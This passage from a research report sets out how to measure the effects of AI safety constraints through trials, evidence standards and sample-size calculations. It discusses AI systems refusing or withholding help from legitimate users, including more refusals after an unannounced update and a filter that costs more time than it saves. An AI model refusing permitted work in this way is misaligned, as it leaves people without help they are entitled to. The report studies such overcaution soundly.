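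Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* introduced two studies, including the one in Sierra Leone, as showing the "positive profound effect AI can have on learning". Ghahramani put the Sierra Leone gain at 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That conversion comes from the technical report and is legitimate, but it sounds more impressive than 0.258 standard deviations because students in low- and middle-income countries typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year. Converting the whole confidence interval the same way gives a range of about two months to about three years.

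The average gain also doesn't apply to every student. Those who started with higher scores gained more, and the trial's estimates imply a gain of only about 0.06 for a student who started one standard deviation below average. The technical report discusses this openly and calls it a problem to solve.

METR faced the opposite temptation when it found that AI had slowed experienced programmers down. In an account of how it chose its wording, METR explains that many of its researchers believed AI was advancing quickly and worried that people would take the result to mean that AI tools were useless. It considered using "Developers Overestimate Speedup" for its main chart and leaving out the slowdown. The evidence that programmers misjudged their speed was stronger and more likely to apply elsewhere, which was a scientific reason to do so.

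METR decided that this would hide a real result, so it put the slowdown in the chart's title. It expected people to share the chart without the paper, so it used the title and subtitle to give the programmers' experience, the size of their projects and the number of people and tasks in the study. It had learned from an earlier paper on the length of tasks AI can complete. Many readers thought that paper covered all tasks, but it covered only software tasks that a computer could score.

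The same approach would work for studies of constraints. "Safer AI helps students learn" would be a poor title for the Sierra Leone trial, because the researchers never switched off the constraint to measure its effect. "Lessons built around Gemini raised maths scores in 12 schools over eight weeks" is longer, but it describes what they compared.

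## Standards for credible evidence

A study that never switches the constraint off can't measure its effect, even if the study has an accurate title and a complete registry entry. Several groups have published standards for AI studies that would prevent many of the errors described so far. But most of these standards cover trials that compare AI with no AI, or tests of a model on its own, so researchers can follow them closely and still not measure the effect of a constraint.

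### What existing standards require

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is the broadest set of standards, with 33 guidelines under five principles. Under these principles, researchers should measure what they claim to measure, make sure the AI caused the difference, define the people and settings to which the result applies, collect enough data to support the conclusion, and let outsiders check the work. For new causal claims, the guidelines replace the usual significance threshold of 0.05 with 0.005. By that standard, the gain in Sierra Leone (a p-value of roughly 0.03) would count only as suggestive, while the improvement in recorded diagnoses in the Nairobi trial would easily meet the threshold.

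Medical researchers have separate standards for different stages of a study. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) covers small, early studies of AI in real clinics. Its checklist, DECIDE-AI, has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* presents SPIRIT-AI, which adds 15 items to an existing checklist for the plan that researchers write before a trial. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items for the published report. Both trial checklists require researchers to state which version of the AI they used, explain how its output affected decisions, and analyse its errors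 or justify not doing so.

Outside medicine, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for how AI companies report tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents.

A well-reported study can still be a poor one, and Vasey and colleagues warn readers not to treat adherence to their checklist as a sign of sound methods. Researchers also skip checklist items. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* reviewed 65 trials and found that they followed a median of 90% of the CONSORT-AI checklist but often left out the version of the algorithm. Only 3 of the 52 journals in the review explicitly endorsed or required CONSORT-AI.

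For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people experienced in running studies of what AI adds to human performance. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 15 were randomised trials that compared people who had AI with a control group. The median study had 110 participants. An effect must be about 0.53 standard deviations or larger for a study with 55 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That minimum is three times the gap between the two tutors in the Turkish exam.

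### What they leave open

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* tells researchers to keep conditions "identical except for AI access" and to give the control group the same interface with the AI turned off. This design is right for measuring C − N but not C − U. The checklist that SPIRIT-AI extends requires researchers to explain their choice of comparison group, but a team could satisfy it by explaining why it compared its AI tutor with textbooks. DECIDE-AI makes a comparison group optional because early studies are usually too small to measure effectiveness.

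A version number also doesn't identify a constraint, because an operator can tighten a filter or rewrite the standing instructions without changing the underlying model. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues about seeing "a lot more refusals from the same exact model" after an unannounced update. Such an update makes a trial comparing AI with no AI harder to interpret, but in a trial of a constraint it changes the treatment being tested.

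STREAM comes closest to dealing with this because it requires companies to specify which safety measures were active during a test. McCaslin and colleagues worry that safeguards can make a model look less dangerous than it is, but safeguards can also make one look less useful than it is. Researchers who study usefulness therefore need the same information.

The advice on sample size suits large effects. When researchers have no earlier results, the guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.35 at the 0.005 significance threshold would detect an effect of 0.18, the size of the Turkish gap, less than one time in five.

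The strict significance threshold reduces false claims that a constraint helps, but it also makes real losses easier to dismiss as "not significant". The guidelines and the SPIRIT checklist both mention non-inferiority trials, but neither explains how much loss of usefulness to accept from a safeguard.

DECIDE-AI leaves out clinicians' trust in a system because medicine has no commonly accepted way to measure it. Vasey and colleagues still believe that trust influences how much a system affects clinicians' decisions.

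### A proposed standard

The ten requirements below are this report's own. They combine parts of the existing standards with remedies for the errors described earlier, and no standards body has reviewed them.

| Requirement | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| 1. An unconstrained arm that uses the same model | Crediting the constraint with the benefit of the AI or of other changes |
| 2. A description of what the constraint does and how often it acts | Missing a large effect on a small share of requests |
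| 3. A fixed model version, or the same updates in every arm on the same day | Mistaking a better model for a better constraint |
| 4. A primary outcome that matters to users | Relying on ratings or activity that don't reflect the benefit |
| 5. A non-inferiority margin | Treating "no significant loss" as no loss |
| 6. A list of the sites to which the result should apply, and a random sample of them | Applying the results of keen volunteers to everyone |
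| 7. Separate records of trust and reliance | Mistaking misplaced trust for a benefit |
| 8. Follow-up that tests whether the effect fades | Mistaking a first reaction for a lasting effect |
| 9. A count of harms in every arm, with its upper bound | Treating an absence of accidents as an absence of risk |
| 10. Registration, independent assessment of outcomes, and publication whatever the result | Seeing only the favourable results |

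The unconstrained arm matters most, because nothing else on the list can replace it.

A study should describe its constraint specifically enough for someone else to build it. "Enhanced safety mode" is too vague. A more useful description might say that an AI tutor withholds the full solution until a pupil has made two attempts, that it did so in 31% of conversations, and that in 4% the pupil had already solved the problem on paper and only wanted to check the answer. The last figure measures how often the constraint gets in the way without serving its purpose.

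The rule of three gives an upper bound on the risk of harm only when a study finds no cases. If a study finds one case, the upper bound on the expected number is 4.7. For two cases it is 6.3, and for five it is 10.5. If 2 of 4,270 pupils receive a harmful reply, the true risk could therefore be as high as 6.3 in 4,270, or about 1 in 680. Researchers should count harms the same way in every arm and include those that the constraint causes, such as when the tutor refuses to talk to a pupil in distress.

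### A classroom trial, step by step

Suppose a group of school districts wants to know whether a maths tutor that withholds full solutions makes pupils learn less. Half the classes get this tutor. The others get the same model with the same lessons and teachers' notes, but it gives the solution whenever a pupil asks. The primary outcome is an exam that pupils sit without AI at the end of the year. Researchers assign whole classes at random, because pupils in the same room would share what their tutors told them.

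The districts decide in advance that they would accept a loss of less than 0.15 standard deviations. A loss of exactly that size would move a median pupil to about the 44th percentile. If pupils' marks were unrelated to one another, each arm would need

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.15² ≈ 700 pupils

The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence interval. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of passing the non-inferiority test if the constraint truly makes no difference. The 2 accounts for chance error in both arms. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of pupils needed.

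But pupils in the same class share a teacher and often a level of ability, so their marks are similar. The within-class correlation measures this similarity as the share of all variation in marks that lies between classes. Suppose it is 0.15, which only happens to be the same number as the margin. With 35 pupils in a class, the sample has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (35 − 1) × 0.15 = 6.1

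A class of 35 therefore provides about as much information as six unrelated pupils. Multiplying the unrounded 697 pupils by 6.1 gives roughly 4,250 pupils, or 122 classes, in each arm.

This number depends on the assumption that the constraint makes no difference. If the constraint lowers marks by 0.05, the trial needs 274 classes per arm, because it has to distinguish a loss of 0.05 from one of 0.15. If the constraint raises marks by 0.05, 69 classes per arm are enough.

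Marks from before the trial can make it much smaller. Earlier marks predict some of the differences in final marks, and researchers can remove the predictable part before comparing the arms. The number of classes per arm is then

697 × [0.15 × (1 − B) + 0.85 × (1 − W) / 35]

where B is the share of the variation between classes that earlier marks explain, and W is the share they explain within classes.

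| What earlier marks explain | Classes per arm |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 122 |
| Half the variation within classes, none between them | 113 |
| Half the variation within classes and half between them | 61 |
| Half the variation within classes and 70% between them | 40 |

Most of the reduction in sample size comes from predicting class averages, because differences between classes cause most of the chance error. Researchers should estimate the reduction from the same schools' past results rather than assume a large one. The Sierra Leone trial had classes of about this size and adjusted for earlier scores, yet a trial with the same precision would still need about 111 classes per arm for a margin of 0.15.

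To meet the other requirements, researchers would draw schools at random from all those in the districts, freeze the model version, and log every withheld solution. They would survey pupils about their trust in the tutor and use the logs to count how often pupils accepted a wrong answer. Markers who don't know which tutor a class had would grade the exam. A second exam after the summer holiday would show whether any difference had lasted.

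With 122 classes per arm, the 95% interval extends about 0.105 on either side of the estimate. The table shows how the districts should interpret four possible results.

| Estimated C − U | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| +0.12 | +0.02 to +0.22 | The constraint raises marks |
| −0.02 | −0.12 to +0.08 | Any loss is smaller than the margin |
| −0.08 | −0.18 to +0.02 | Inconclusive |
| −0.16 | −0.26 to −0.06 | The constraint lowers marks |

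A constraint can also pass this test because hardly anyone used the tutor. Suppose withholding solutions lowers marks by 0.20 among pupils who use the tutor, but only 15% use it, as in the Maryland trial. The average loss is 0.03, so the constraint will probably pass. Intention-to-treat analysis therefore makes a false claim of harmlessness more likely, even though it makes a false claim of benefit less likely. Researchers should report use in both arms and repeat the analysis for classes that used the tutor as planned, although that comparison is less reliable.

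A third group without AI would also show whether the unconstrained tutor has any benefit for the constraint to reduce. This group can be much smaller than the other two. With 27 classes in it, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.25 from the unconstrained tutor.

That benefit also helps determine whether 0.15 is a sensible margin. If the unconstrained tutor adds 0.25, a constraint could remove almost 60% of the benefit and still fall within the margin. Preserving at least half the benefit would require a margin of 0.125 and 175 classes per arm. In a country like Sierra Leone, a loss of 0.15 could equal a year's typical progress, so a ministry there should probably choose a much smaller margin.

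### Four levels of evidence

Few studies will meet all ten requirements, so readers also need a way to rank weaker evidence. The following scale is part of the same proposal and applies only to the constraint effect.

- **Level 1:** surveys and other comparisons in which many things differ besides the constraint.
- **Level 2:** studies that have either a randomised trial in real use or a constraint that varies, but not both.
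- **Level 3:** a single randomised trial in real use in which some people get AI without the constraint.
- **Level 4:** several such trials at different sites, with the same model in both arms and every result published.

Level 4 requires replication because first results are often wrong or too large. According to research cited in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences hold up when other teams test them with new data. Effects in the repeat studies are typically less than half the original size.

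| Level | Study | Main limitation as evidence about a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | EY's survey of executives | The same people reported the safeguards and the results |
| 1 | Tejada-Simón's pharmacy tutors | Compared classes from different years |
| 1 | Wang and colleagues' comparison of models | The models differed in many ways |
| 2 | Guided Learning in Sierra Leone | No class had ordinary Gemini |
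| 2 | Khanmigo in Tennessee | The tutor withheld answers from everyone |
| 2 | LearnLM in UK schools | Tutors reviewed every message |
| 2 | AI Consult in Nairobi | Clinicians kept control in both arms |
| 2 | Hong and colleagues' guardrails | Language models played the customers |
| 2 | OpenAI's controlled pair of models | Both models had a safety constraint |
| 2 | Kireyev's chat logs | Measured whether people kept chatting |
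| 2 | Bo and colleagues' withheld answers | Two quiz questions in an online experiment |
| 3 | GPT Base and GPT Tutor in Turkey | The constrained tutor also had the solutions |
| 3 | Iris and ChatGPT in Munich | Two different products in one 90-minute exercise |
| 3 | Round 5 of the Ash tests | Other instructions may have changed, and the outcome was next-day return |
| 3 | Facebook's quality filters | Measured activity on a news feed |
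| 4 | None of the studies discussed so far | |

A study's level shows how directly it bears on the constraint effect, not its overall quality. The Sierra Leone trial lasted longer and covered more schools than either tutoring experiment at level 3, and a ministry choosing between Gemini and no AI should give it more weight. A careful study of chat logs can also be more informative about refusals than a badly run trial. The ten requirements help readers judge how far to trust a study.

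### Is an unconstrained arm ethical?

Switching off a safeguard for a trial can expose people to the harm it was meant to prevent, so an ethics committee should sometimes refuse to approve the trial. No trial should let half its users get instructions for making a nerve agent. A filter that blocks such instructions protects other people, so it can be worth having even if it makes the chatbot less useful. Researchers can still measure part of how much the filter hinders legitimate users, for example by asking chemists to review a sample of blocked requests and count the harmless ones.

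Many constraints are easier to test because the unconstrained system is already available. Pupils can get full solutions from a chatbot on their phones, so a trial that gives half of them a similar tutor at school may add little risk. The trial may also reveal a harm that is already widespread, as the Turkish experiment did. Leaving a constraint untested is also risky, since it may keep help from people who need it.

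Researchers can limit the danger by deciding in advance when to stop. Suppose they expect one pupil in 2,000 to receive a harmful reply from the unconstrained tutor, or about two in an arm of 4,270. If they are right and plan to stop at the sixth case, they will stop needlessly about 2% of the time. If the true rate is one in 400, they will stop 95% of the time.

A company can also switch off its filter only for less dangerous requests, such as violent fiction, if it makes clear that the result applies only to those requests.

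### Can trials keep up with new models?

An AI model may be replaced before a year-long trial of it ends. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted AI companies to guarantee access to fixed versions for the length of a study. That would keep the treatment constant, but the result might describe a model that few people still use. The alternative, described earlier, is to give each new model to both arms.

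A result can stay useful longer if the constraint is separate from the model. For example, a rule that staff must approve large payments can stay the same across five models. When the company adopts a new model, it can check with little effort how often the rule takes effect and how often the intervention is correct.

The filter in the opening section saved a net 200 minutes per 1,000 requests because it stopped 10 real mistakes. If a better model makes only 3 of those mistakes, the filter saves 180 minutes but still wastes 400, a net loss of 220. The company would have good reason to repeat the trial or remove the filter. If the numbers had barely changed, the old result would probably still be a reasonable guide.

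This check is less reliable for constraints that developers train into a model, because each new model may refuse in different ways. Evidence about those constraints will often stop applying when the model is replaced.

### Is it worth the cost?

A trial with 244 classes is a large undertaking, and some researchers doubt that studies of AI and human skill should aim for statistical power at all. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten people with no laboratory experience to insert a gene into bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a protein. Three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. A gap of at least that size would arise by chance about half the time.

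Romero-Severson and colleagues think people differ too much for formal tests to make sense in this kind of study, which can take months to plan and run. They recommend keeping detailed records of how people use the AI and where they get stuck. This would help in studying safety constraints, since watching ten biologists deal with refusals could show which refusals stop their work and why. It can't show whether a constraint leaves biologists better or worse off on average, so its best use is in designing a larger trial.

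Several organisations can share the cost of the larger trial. Ten districts, each with 12 or 13 classes per arm, would together provide about as many classes as the example needs, as long as they use the same exam and all publish their results. Their results would also show how much the effect differs from place to place, which results from one large district could not. Using existing exams and records also saves money.

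Not every constraint needs a trial. Testing a filter that acts on one in 100,000 requests would take an enormous trial, and the company would learn more by reading the blocked requests. A trial is much better suited to an approval step that interrupts thousands of employees every day.

### When a full trial is impossible

Researchers who can't keep a separate unconstrained arm for the whole study have other options, each of which gives something up.

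| Design | What it measures | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered introduction | The effect of adding the constraint while some groups wait | The long-term effect, because eventually nobody is waiting |
| Two strengths of a constraint | The difference between a strict and a looser version | The effect of having any constraint at all |
| Natural variation in logs | The effect on similar requests that the system treated differently | Random assignment, and any outcome the logs don't record |

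Staggered introduction is often the cheapest option. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called it a missed opportunity, because companies often release products in phases anyway. If the order depends on server capacity, the early and late groups may be similar enough to compare. Choosing the order at random is safer and would put the study at level 3 for as long as some groups are waiting.

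An ethics committee that would refuse to let a trial remove a safeguard may allow one that compares two strengths of it, but the result can mislead. Suppose pupils average 50 marks with a tutor that gives solutions freely, 54 if it makes them try once first, 54 if it makes them try three times, and 49 if it never gives the solution. A trial that compares one attempt with three will find no difference, and readers may conclude that the constraint doesn't matter, even though both versions raise the average by 4 marks over the unconstrained tutor. The trial would also miss that never giving the solution lowers the average by 1.

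Researchers can use logs without changing the product. Kireyev's method doesn't work for a filter that always blocks the same requests, but regression discontinuity can if the filter has a fixed cut-off. Suppose it blocks every request with a risk score above 0.80. Requests that score 0.79 and 0.81 are probably much alike, but the filter blocks only the second, so researchers can compare what users do after each. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* accepts this design, among others, when a randomised trial isn't feasible. The comparison could show that borderline refusals do more harm than good, which would be a reason to raise the cut-off. It gives no information about requests that score 0.99, where the filter may be preventing most of the harm.
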